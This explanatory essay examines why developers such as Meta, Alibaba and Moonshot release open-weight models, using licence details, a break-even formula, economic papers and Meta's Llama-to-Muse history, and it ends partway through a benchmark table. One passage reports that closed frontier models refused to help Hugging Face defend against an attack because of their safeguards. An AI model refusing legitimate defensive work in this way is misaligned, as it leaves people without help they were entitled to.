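# Why developers behind the AI frontier release open-weight models, and whether they will continue

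## What is an open-weight model, and who has released strong ones?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to the models. But OpenAI has also released strong open-weight models, as have the American company Meta, the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the French start-up Mistral.

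Releasing strong open-weight models is puzzling because they cost so much to build. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Developers that do give models away have had reasons ranging from cloud sales to national influence. Whether those reasons make sense and will last depends on what a company hands over when it publishes weights.

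### What a download allows

A language model consists of an architecture, a fixed plan of calculations, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that fill the plan in. The Open Source Initiative defines weights as "the set of learned parameters that overlay the model architecture". During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. With a closed model, inference happens only on computers that the developer or its partners control. Customers use the model through an app or through an API, an interface that takes in their text and returns the model's reply, with charges based on the amount of text.

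Two models that Meta launched in 2026 show the difference. Muse Spark came out on 8 April as a closed model. The public could use it only inside Meta's own assistant, and Meta offered an API in "private preview" to selected partners (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Meta had made it by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

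*Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public site for sharing models, describes the hardware needed to run and adapt Glimmer. The model's 30 billion weights take up two bytes each, or about 60 gigabytes in total, so it fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Users with less memory can compress the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and Meta supplied compressed copies. According to Verdict, Meta says that Glimmer runs on a Mac or a PC with a single consumer graphics card. The user's documents then never leave the machine. Users can also fine-tune the model, that is, continue its training on their own examples. Training only a small set of added weights needs one 80-gigabyte chip, and retraining all the weights needs eight.

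Someone using Muse Spark in April could do none of this. They could only type questions and read the answers, on Meta's terms, for as long as Meta chose to run the service.

The developer's terms can prevent legitimate uses of a closed model. When Hugging Face came under attack from what RedMonk calls "rogue OpenAI elements", its staff asked closed frontier models for help with the defence, but the models' safeguards led them to refuse. Hugging Face instead used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

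The largest open models are far too big to run on a desktop computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most people who use K3 therefore still pay for an API, but companies other than Moonshot can sell it to them. On the day of release, seven companies were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The developer may also reserve some features for its own service. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes the hosted Qwen3.8-Max as a version of the downloadable model with more features, including the ability to read images.

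### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models open source, as Hugging Face did in its headline for Muse Glimmer. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than the weights. Its Open Source AI Definition says that users must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable in practice, the developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

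The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself. Some critics think this is too lenient, since nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without its data. The Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, and would shut out fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing records.

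Even on the more lenient rule, few well-known models qualify. When volunteers tested the definition on existing systems, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. T5 came from Google and the others from research groups. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, Mixtral despite having a standard open-source licence. In *Open Source AI is a lie, but it doesn't have to be*, jacobhaimes explains that Mistral released the weights under Apache 2.0 but did not release everything else that describes how it made them. Someone who downloads such a model can adapt it but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

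Licences vary as much as the contents of releases do. Apache 2.0, which also covers Muse Glimmer, is one of the more permissive licences. Anyone may use, alter and sell the model if they keep the legal notices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called it an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". The Llama 2 licence, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

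Moonshot has moved the other way. Its licence for Kimi K2, in July 2025, added a single condition to a standard permissive text: very large commercial products had to display the model's name. The licence for K3, printed in full on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps that condition and adds a heavier one, which works out roughly as follows:

- A bank that runs K3 purely for its own staff owes Moonshot nothing, whatever the bank's size.
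- A start-up that builds K3 into an app can do so free. It must show the name "Kimi K3" once the app passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.
- A cloud company that sells access to K3 itself must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months.

The last threshold counts all of the company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the figure "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A licence like this, which requires large resellers to pay the developer but does not affect most users, is called a revenue-sharing licence. Alibaba's largest open model and Meta's Muse Spark Open also have custom licences with commercial restrictions.

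It is unclear how enforceable any of these conditions are. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, and a licence that rests on copyright has little force if it doesn't.

### Frontier and followers

The frontier is the capability level of the strongest models at a given time, and a follower is a developer whose best model is below that level. In 2026 the models at the frontier are closed, and the best open-weight models come from followers.

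A model can trail the best closed models and still lead the open ones. In the summer of 2026, RedMonk reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real faults in software. It came behind two closed models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and ahead of every other model that anyone could download. On the Vals Index, a set of more practical tasks, K3 came tenth. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, released soon after, ranked fifth overall and second among open models on a widely used combined index, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims a lead only among American open models, which leaves the Chinese ones out of the comparison.

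### The main releases and reversals

Publishing model weights predates the industry that now debates the practice. Researchers released the weights of the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012, and OpenAI released those of GPT-1 in 2018. The table starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld.

| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | Withheld at first; full release in November 2019 |
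| 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | Closed |
| February 2023 | Meta | Llama | Open to approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | Open, commercial use allowed |
| August 2023 | Alibaba | Qwen-7B | Open |
| September 2023 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | Open |
| December 2023 | Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | Open |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Open |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Open |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Closed |
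| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 | Open |
| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open |
| 10 August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| 13 August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Open; API access from 3 August |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Open |
| November 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open, after earlier app and API access |
| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese laboratories at first built their own models on top of Meta's Llama. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2, a later version of the model Meta launched in April (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta wants to keep its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

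Developers often launch a model before releasing its weights. Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August through its API and its workplace platform QwenWork, and promised the weights for the following week. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the same order of events for K3.1 Pro. Until the weights are released, the developer is the only seller of access to the model.

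When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights in November, it returned to its earlier practice of keeping its top "Max" models closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the model with earlier flagships. But according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026), the August release of Qwen3.8-2.4T was the first time Alibaba had opened a Max model. Alibaba had already released weights for models below that grade, and the Qwen team's list includes Qwen3.5 models of between 0.8 and 397 billion parameters, published in February and March 2026.

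### Why release cannot be undone

Every reversal in the table applies only to later models, because a developer can delete its own download page but not the copies other people have made. When Alibaba didn't release the weights of Qwen4-Max, people who had downloaded Qwen3.8 still had its weights. Llama users could likewise keep using their models after Meta made Muse Spark closed.

The licences allow people to make more of those copies. Under Apache 2.0, the copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable. The K3 licence lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the weights free of charge, and has no clause letting Moonshot recall them. On Hugging Face, an account named DD54 already has a page for a model called *Kimi-K3*, alongside Moonshot's own. RedMonk concludes that open-weight models are "not a genie that can be put back in a bottle", and doubts that even bans and sanctions would change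 this.

A developer can change its mind more easily if it keeps a model closed. If people misuse the model, the developer can block their accounts, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. It can also release the weights later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 after nine months. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer choose to keep them private, so a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken delay.

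This is why the motives of a few companies matter even to people who will never download a model. If every strong model were closed, only a few developers would hold strong AI, and they would decide who else could use it and for what. Each open release adds an unknown number of independent holders, including companies, universities, governments and criminals. Hardware limits how many of them can run the model. Muse Glimmer needs a good home computer. Meta showed the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open running on two Apple desktop machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3 still needs a rack of servers, which rules out most individuals but very few governments or large firms.

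## When does a developer gain by giving a model away?

In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), Joel Spolsky, co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, made the standard business case for giving software away. Large companies were paying teams of programmers to write open-source software, and Spolsky argued that they did so because it was good business, regardless of their views on software freedom.

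Spolsky's rule was that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. If flights to Miami become cheaper, more people need hotel rooms there, so hotel owners want flights to cost as little as possible. To commoditize a product is to push its price towards the lowest that sellers can sustain, which is the price that arises when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods.

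Spolsky's main example was IBM, which was spending millions on open-source software while becoming a consulting company. Businesses that install large software systems also hire consultants, so cheaper software meant more demand for consulting. The same argument applies to a cloud company that gives away a language model, because anyone who downloads the model still needs computers to run it, which the cloud company rents out.

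The strategy can go wrong. Sun Microsystems made its money from hardware and gave away software, which fits the rule. But it also promoted Java, which let the same program run on any maker's machine and so made Sun's hardware easier to replace with a rival's. Netscape gave away its browser to sell server software, but the server business did badly. Even a price of zero may not make a product a commodity, since people who know Microsoft Office find it slow and annoying to switch to something else.

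Spolsky also conceded that Netscape's managers probably had no such plan. Its programmers may simply have got their way, and the result happened to suit the company. The same doubt applies to any neat explanation of why an AI company released a model.

The rule also leaves out who gains. A free model raises demand for every cloud company's computers, but the developer that paid for the model profits only from the added demand for its own.

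### The break-even lead

A developer that opens a model also gives up what it could have charged for access. The following illustration, with invented numbers, compares the two sums over a year:

- **N** is the number of times buyers use the model.
- **p** is what they will pay per use for each point of quality, on a 100-point test.
- **L** is the lead over the best free model, in points.
- **B** is the extra profit that openness brings elsewhere in the developer's business.
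- **D** is the loss from rivals using the weights, for example to build a better product of their own.

Buyers of a closed model can always download the best free one instead. They will therefore pay only for the points by which the closed model is better, and selling access brings in N × p × L. A developer that opens the model loses this income and gains B − D. Opening pays if

B − D > N × p × L

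Suppose N is 100 million, p is $1, and B is $300 million. Each point of lead is then worth $100 million a year.

| Lead over the best free model | Income from selling access | Net gain from opening if D = 0 | Net gain from opening if D = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| 2 points | $200 million | $100 million | 0 |
| 3 points | $300 million | 0 | −$100 million |
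| 5 points | $500 million | −$200 million | −$300 million |
| 10 points | $1 billion | −$700 million | −$800 million |

The break-even lead is 3 points if rivals do no harm with the weights, and 2 points if they do $100 million of harm.

In the formula, income from access depends on a model's lead over the best free model, not on its own quality. A model that scores 90 when the best free one scores 89 earns no more than a model that scores 40 against 39. One company's release can therefore change another's decision. Suppose a developer is selling a model with a 5-point lead, and a rival publishes one that cuts the lead to 2. The developer's income from access falls from $500 million to $200 million. If B is still $300 million and D is zero, the developer now does better by opening its own model too.

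A growing market has the opposite effect. If N doubles to 200 million uses, the break-even lead falls from 3 points to 1.5, unless B also grows.

In practice, developers have options between fully open and fully closed. A developer can publish the weights and still charge for running the model, though others can undercut it. It can also keep some of the income on the right-hand side of the formula by using a revenue-sharing licence, or by selling access for a few weeks before releasing the weights. The formula leaves out what a developer might earn by keeping a strong model for its own exclusive use, which would be another reason to stay closed.

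### Why past training cost drops out

The inequality leaves out training cost because, once a model is trained, that money has been spent whether the developer publishes the weights or sells access. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an estimate of around $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026. Subtracting that amount from both sides doesn't change which side is larger. Matt Garman's remark that he wouldn't give away something he had spent billions to build is therefore a poor guide to what to do with a finished model.

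The training cost matters more when deciding whether to build a model. Before training, the developer can still keep its money, so a model is worth building only if the better option, selling access or giving it away, is worth more than the training cost. With B at $300 million and D at zero, a $200 million training run pays for itself even if the developer expects to give the model away. At $400 million, training is worthwhile only if the model will lead by more than 4 points, and the developer would sell access to any such model because the break-even lead is 3 points. Higher training costs can thus reduce the number of open releases even if nobody changes their mind about openness, because developers don't build the models they would have given away.

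Developers also don't know in advance how good a model will be. Suppose a training run is equally likely to produce a lead of 5 points or 1 point. A company that always sells access earns $500 million with the larger lead and $100 million with the smaller one, for an average of $300 million. A company that always opens its models earns $300 million either way. But a company that waits for the result, then sells the strong model or opens the weak one, can expect an average of $400 million. It could therefore justify spending $350 million on the run, while a company committed to either fixed policy could not. A developer with a record of open releases may have been deciding case by case, and it has a financial reason not to promise more of them.

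### What 86 models show

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) offers an economic model of how B could work. In it, a technology firm owns some of the applications that could use a language model, and other companies own the rest. Anyone who builds on an open model also improves it for the next period. By opening its model, the firm gives up the fees it could charge outsiders but gets everyone's improvements for its own applications. If it keeps the model closed, it has to make all the improvements itself, and outsiders who won't pay use and improve the best free model instead.

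The firm then has a break-even lead, as in the illustration. It opens the model below that lead and keeps it closed above. Habibi derives some less obvious results too:

- A firm that plans to stay closed should charge less than the price that would bring in the most money this year. Each customer it prices out goes off and improves the free rival.
- Firms of middling size have the most reason to open. A small firm has few applications that would benefit, so it prefers the fees. A very large one does most of the improving itself and gains little from outsiders.
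- If outsiders contribute little enough, the firm never opens, even when its lead is tiny.
- A firm with a small lead gains from a productive open-source community, and a firm with a large lead gains from a weak one. Habibi connects this to large technology companies' calls to regulate open releases.

Habibi argues that language models have so many uses that even the largest technology companies cover only a middling share of them. Microsoft's patent applications on text generation cover 12% of the technology categories that appear in such applications, and IBM, which has the most applications, covers about 25%. Habibi's economic model uses illustrative parameter values, so it predicts the direction of effects but not their size.

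Habibi based the estimates on 86 models from a catalogue that Stanford University maintains. All of them have scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing earns 25 out of 100. Each model's lead is its score minus that of the best open model available at the time. Habibi used a linear regression to estimate how the chance of release varies with that lead.

A model whose lead was 10 points larger was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Given the standard errors, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 4 and 16. Once the regression included the lead, a model's own score made almost no difference, which fits the formula, where only the lead matters.

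For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to release a model. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, the large technology firms in the data, were about 21 points more likely to do so than other companies. As a result, at a given lead, a model from one of these three was about as likely to be open as one from a university or a non-profit.

These correlations are evidence against the idea that companies publish models regardless of how far ahead they are. They cannot show that a larger lead causes a company to keep a model closed, because leads were not assigned at random and at least two other explanations would produce the same pattern. A start-up that plans from the beginning to sell access can raise more money, buy more computing power and so build a larger lead, in which case the business plan explains both the lead and the decision to keep the model closed.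 Or a developer may worry about misuse and hold back models that go well beyond what people can already download, which would also make the lead matter more than the score.

The result for large firms is less certain. It rests on three companies, and its margin of error runs from about 3 to 39 points. Meta's policy under one chief executive could account for much of it. Habibi notes that Google kept its flagship models closed and opened smaller ones. The standard errors are also calculated as if the 86 models were independent, although many come from the same few developers. The sample excludes models without a published MMLU score, which probably leaves out weaker ones.

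The probability of release falls by only about one percentage point for each point of lead, as we would expect if N, B and D differed widely between companies. If every developer had a break-even lead of 3 points, they would release every model below that lead and none above it. A model's lead therefore helps predict whether it will be released but doesn't determine it. The regression that includes the type of developer leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained.

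Habibi's mechanism also depends on outsiders doing useful work on open models. The paper finds some support for this in a rise in programming activity among language-model researchers after Meta released LLaMA.

### When customers get used to a model

A company that has built a product on one model has learned where it fails and how to get good results from it, and would have to relearn some of that after switching. The formula leaves this out and assumes that customers leave as soon as a free model is good enough. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study how this relearning affects a developer's choices. They assume that competing models are about equally capable, so a developer's lead plays no part in their analysis.

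Their economic model has two periods and three companies. An incumbent developer sets a high or low fee and a level of openness, which covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. A deployer, such as the maker of a coding assistant, adapts the incumbent's AI model for its users. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival AI model at the low fee, and the deployer either stays with the incumbent or switches.

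Openness cuts both ways for the incumbent. It makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer invests more, its product attracts more use, and it gains experience that makes staying attractive. But the deployer can reuse some of the published material with the entrant's model, which makes leaving cheaper. It stays only if the savings from experience are at least as large as the savings from reuse. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how fast experience builds up:

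- **Harvest.** If experience counts for little, the incumbent will lose the customer anyway. It opens fully to encourage use now, charges the high fee, and lets the deployer go.
- **Defend.** If experience counts for more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile. The incumbent still charges the high fee, but restricts openness so that leaving is harder.
- **Dominate.** If experience counts for a great deal, the incumbent drops to the low fee. The deployer then uses the model so much that the incumbent can be fairly open and still keep it.

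Openness therefore falls and then rises as customers become more attached. In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, full openness is 1.5. Their formulas give an openness of 1.5 under Harvest, about 0.3 when the incumbent first moves to Defend, and about 1.1 when it first moves to Dominate.

In a different account of D, an open release hurts the incumbent by making its customers easier to poach. This matters only if the incumbent expected to keep those customers, so a developer that expects little repeat business has less to lose.

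Xu and colleagues also ask what happens if a government requires full openness. In their model, the incumbent can then no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee to build up experience. It switches to Harvest and raises the fee. If the higher fee does more harm than the extra openness does good, overall welfare falls, an outcome they call the openness trap.

In one numerical example just inside the trap, experience builds up quickly and the incumbent would have chosen Dominate without the rule. The rule raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, because the model was nearly open already, but the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer invests less in its product in the first period (3.1 instead of 5.4) and slightly more in the second (14.1 instead of 13.6). The combined total of all three companies' profits and the benefit to users falls by about 3%.

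With these values, however, the trap occurs only in a small part of the range of experience effects that the model allows, at the very top. The same rule makes society better off where the incumbent would have chosen Defend, and changes nothing where it would have chosen Harvest. The trap can also disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to the new model. In this theory, the incumbent can open fully and still charge a high fee, which is hard to do once anyone may download the weights and sell access to them. The trap is therefore more a warning about forced disclosure by companies that control their own hosting than a prediction about open weights.

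### When regulators reward openness

Governments can also leave the choice to developers but change their incentives. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models such a rule as a game. A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty for models that fall short. The generalist, which has built a general-purpose model, then bargains over how to split the revenue with a specialist that could adapt the model to a particular field. The generalist then picks a level of openness from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

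In the game, without regulation, a generalist with a strong model keeps it closed because it already earns good money. A generalist with a weak model may open it partway, because it needs the specialist's improvements to have something worth selling. In the real releases that Qiu and colleagues plot, better-performing models similarly have more closed components. The game has only one generalist, so it cannot separate the effect of a model's quality from the effect of its lead over free alternatives. Habibi's regression can separate them, and there the lead was what mattered.

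The effect of an openness rule depends on how strong the model is, how much openness the rule requires and how large the penalty is. If the model is weak, the penalty can push the generalist to a level of openness at which both companies earn more, because the specialist improves the model a great deal. If the model is strong, a moderate rule moves income from the generalist to the specialist, who does more with the better access. If the regulator demands too much openness but sets too small a penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so both companies lose and the model is no more open than before. If the required openness and the penalty are both very high, the generalist withdraws the model.

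The penalty needed to change a company's decision rises with the standard of openness and the quality of the model. Legal privileges for open source should therefore work best on models that have the least commercial value. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out the safety risks of open models and competition between generalists, so it can't show how much openness a government should want.

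### Why laggards open their models

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, reached much the same conclusion in March 2024, when his company's models were closed. An interviewer from Tencent News asked whether companies could build on open-source models, and Yang replied that these trailed the closed ones and would continue to. According to the translation in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, he added, "If I have a leading model today, open-sourcing it is most likely unreasonable." He said that laggards might do it, or that a company might open a small model to disrupt the market, since the model was worthless anyway.

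If a model is worthless, N × p × L is close to zero, so even a small B is reason enough to release it. But a developer behind the frontier can still have a lead over free models. Kimi K3, for example, trailed the best closed models but led the open ones. Under the formula, it seems Moonshot could have charged for that lead.

A developer whose closed model trails the leader's can't charge as much as the formula suggests, because the two models compete for the same buyers. Suppose the best free model scores 70, the follower's model 75 and the leader's 80, and buyers still value each point at $1 per use. If the leader charges $6 for its ten extra points, buyers come out $4 ahead. The follower has to leave them at least as well off, so it can charge at most $1 for its five extra points. With 100 million uses a year, it would earn at most $100 million from its lead over the free model, compared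 with $500 million under the simple formula. It should then open its model if B − D exceeds $100 million. So a developer whose model is better than every open one can still have the same reasons as a laggard to release it. Habibi's theory doesn't include closed rivals, and Habibi lists competition between developers as a subject for further work.

Yang's talk of disrupting the market also suggests a different motive from Spolsky's. IBM wanted cheap software because it sold consulting, whereas a laggard may want cheap models because its rivals make their money from expensive ones. Kotasthane and colleagues describe this as commoditizing a competitor's core product, and note that a free model can hold down others' prices if it is good enough for most uses. This explains how the leader is hurt better than it explains how the laggard gains. Lower prices at OpenAI or Anthropic bring Moonshot no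 income by themselves, and every other competitor benefits from them without paying for the free model. The motive makes most sense for a company that expects to win some of the customers who leave the leader, or that would otherwise have to buy the leader's models itself.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. A month later, an interviewer asked Yang whether this reflected a belief or a market manoeuvre, and he said it was a mix of both. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, he said that opening the weights did not help improve the base model, the benefit central to Habibi's theory, but that it did help Moonshot find customers. He gave the example of a start-up that wants to build an assistant for lawyers and can train one on top of K2.

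## Why do Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia release models?

Meta makes its money from advertising, Alibaba mostly from online shopping and cloud computing, and Nvidia from chips. Unlike Moonshot, which has to make money from its models, these companies can afford to give a model away if it helps their main business, as free software helped IBM sell consulting.

Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia can afford to train these models. Meta's revenue for July to September 2026 was $64.60 billion (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). A $200 million training run, the estimate cited earlier for a frontier open-weight model, would be about 0.3% of that. Meta's gains from a release, and its losses in sales and to stronger rivals, matter much more than the training cost.

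### The case for Llama in 2024

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, explained the company's reasons in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1. He argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but he was also frank about what Meta would gain.

One reason was Zuckerberg's experience with Apple. People use Facebook and Instagram largely on phones, and Apple decides what apps on its phones may do. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI* reports his complaint about this control. If Meta came to depend on a competitor's closed model, the competitor could likewise restrict what Meta built, or raise the price.

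That is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but not to publish it, since Meta would be just as free of OpenAI if it kept Llama to itself. Zuckerberg argued that a model with only one user would fall behind. Outsiders build software tools for a popular model, tune chips to run it and find cheaper ways of using it. If nobody else used Llama, they would do this work for some other model, and Llama would lose ground to it, as closed versions of the Unix operating system did to the open-source Linux.

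So Meta needed Llama to become the industry standard. Entrepreneur quotes Zuckerberg as saying that this required its models to be open "generation after generation". Developers have less reason to build around an open model if they expect the next version to be closed.

Zuckerberg also argued that outside developers' work on Llama would save Meta money. He pointed to the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server and data centre designs. Suppliers standardised on the designs, and he said this had saved Meta billions of dollars.

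Small improvements in how a model runs can also be worth a lot at that scale. With Muse Spark Open, in 2026, Meta supplied new low-level code that made individual calculations between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast, but made the whole model only 3% faster on one type of AMD chip. A hypothetical company that spent $10 billion a year running models would still save almost $300 million from a 3% speed-up. If an outsider finds and publishes the improvement, Meta gets the saving without paying for the research, as long as its own services run on a similar model.

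Meta also had no model sales to lose. Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" in the way it would for companies that sell access (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). He also thought AI was so competitive that any one model gave its owner little advantage over the next best. In terms of the break-even formula, Meta earned nothing from access, and its lead was too small for it to earn much by selling it.

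All of this depended on circumstances that could change. Meta could start selling access, or its models could fall so far behind that nobody wanted them as a standard. Zuckerberg named another possibility on a podcast in 2024, saying that it might not be safe to release a model openly after a significant change in capabilities.

### How Muse came to be closed

Meta took longer to release weights before it stopped releasing them. RedMonk counts no delay between the announcement of Llama 2 and the release of its weights, but a 96-day delay for Llama 3.1. Meta never released the weights of a later model, Behemoth.

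In June 2025 Zuckerberg announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had just sold Meta a stake for $14.3 billion. A month later he published a post about "personal superintelligence", AI beyond human ability that would serve each user's goals. He still wanted to share its benefits widely, but he wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan also mentions a commercial reason for caution, that rivals can copy and adapt whatever a company publishes.

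The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but withheld the weights. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that Meta had rebuilt it from scratch over nine months. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama, which had drawn a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings. On the day of Spark's release, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta cited safety as its reason for withholding Spark's weights.

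On 9 July Meta opened a public API for Muse Spark 1.1. Quartz (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had charged businesses for access to one of its models. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text in which AI companies measure use). Zuckerberg said this was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. Meta kept the model off outside marketplaces such as OpenRouter, so developers had to buy access from Meta.

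By a rough calculation, these sales matter little next to advertising for now. If customers send three input tokens for every output token, Meta collects an average of $2 per million tokens. To add 1% to its revenue for one quarter, it would have to process about 323 trillion tokens, or 3.5 trillion a day. But when Meta opens a model, it gives up money it could earn in future from selling access, and OpenAI and Anthropic have built large businesses on such sales. Meta also has a reason to want the money soon. Quartz describes the API as part of an effort to show investors a return on the company's AI spending, which Wall Street was pressing Zuckerberg about.

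### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published a second long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. It says much less about Meta's own savings than his 2024 essay did. It mainly argues that superintelligence will be safe only if many people have it, because they will then keep one another in check.

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, cases would be decided on their merits more often than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

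This is an argument for giving people access to AI, which doesn't require releasing weights. A free app on Meta's servers would put the lawyer in everyone's pocket just as well, and Zuckerberg mostly promises access of this kind: free agents for billions of people, an auction to set the price of extra computing, and a private mode in which Meta cannot see the user's data. Open weights would also make people independent of Meta, and the essay does defend open models as a way to prevent centralisation. Even so, Zuckerberg promises only to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

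In 2024 he reasoned that rivals were close behind, so giving a model away gave up little advantage. In 2026 he still believed that others copy innovations within months, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion: because people always want the most advanced model, "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Both can be true if the market has grown, since a short lead is worth more when more customers will pay for it. But a company that values a short lead this highly has a strong reason to delay publishing its best model.

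In his essay, Zuckerberg also appeals to national power. He expects open models to account for a large share of AI use worldwide and wants the best of them to be American. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models and instead asks the US government to ease the rules on training data and protect distillation, so that American developers can compete. Looser rules would help Meta train closed models too. Nolan (2026), a reporter, infers in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the return to openness gives Meta a political argument for government support, and that Meta may also have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

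### Did the promised weights appear?

In August Meta also promised to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) gives the timing as "in coming weeks". Meta released the weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 66 days after the promise.

By then the model was no longer Meta's best. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced a stronger series, which developers could use only through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code. The same announcement compares Wonder with Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta also had a newer model in the Spark line. Meta kept its August promise, which had sounded like a plan to give away its leading model, but it had already replaced the model it released. According to Kitson, Wang has since said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and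 performance.

Muse Spark Open also differs slightly from the 1.2 model that Meta sells. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta gave the open model extra safety training, because people who download the weights run them without the protections built into Meta's own services. Meta says the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release.

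How much income did Meta give up? Its own test results suggest that in coding it was not much:

| Test | Muse Spark Open | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 76.4 | Kimi K3 scored 85; GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 were also ahead |
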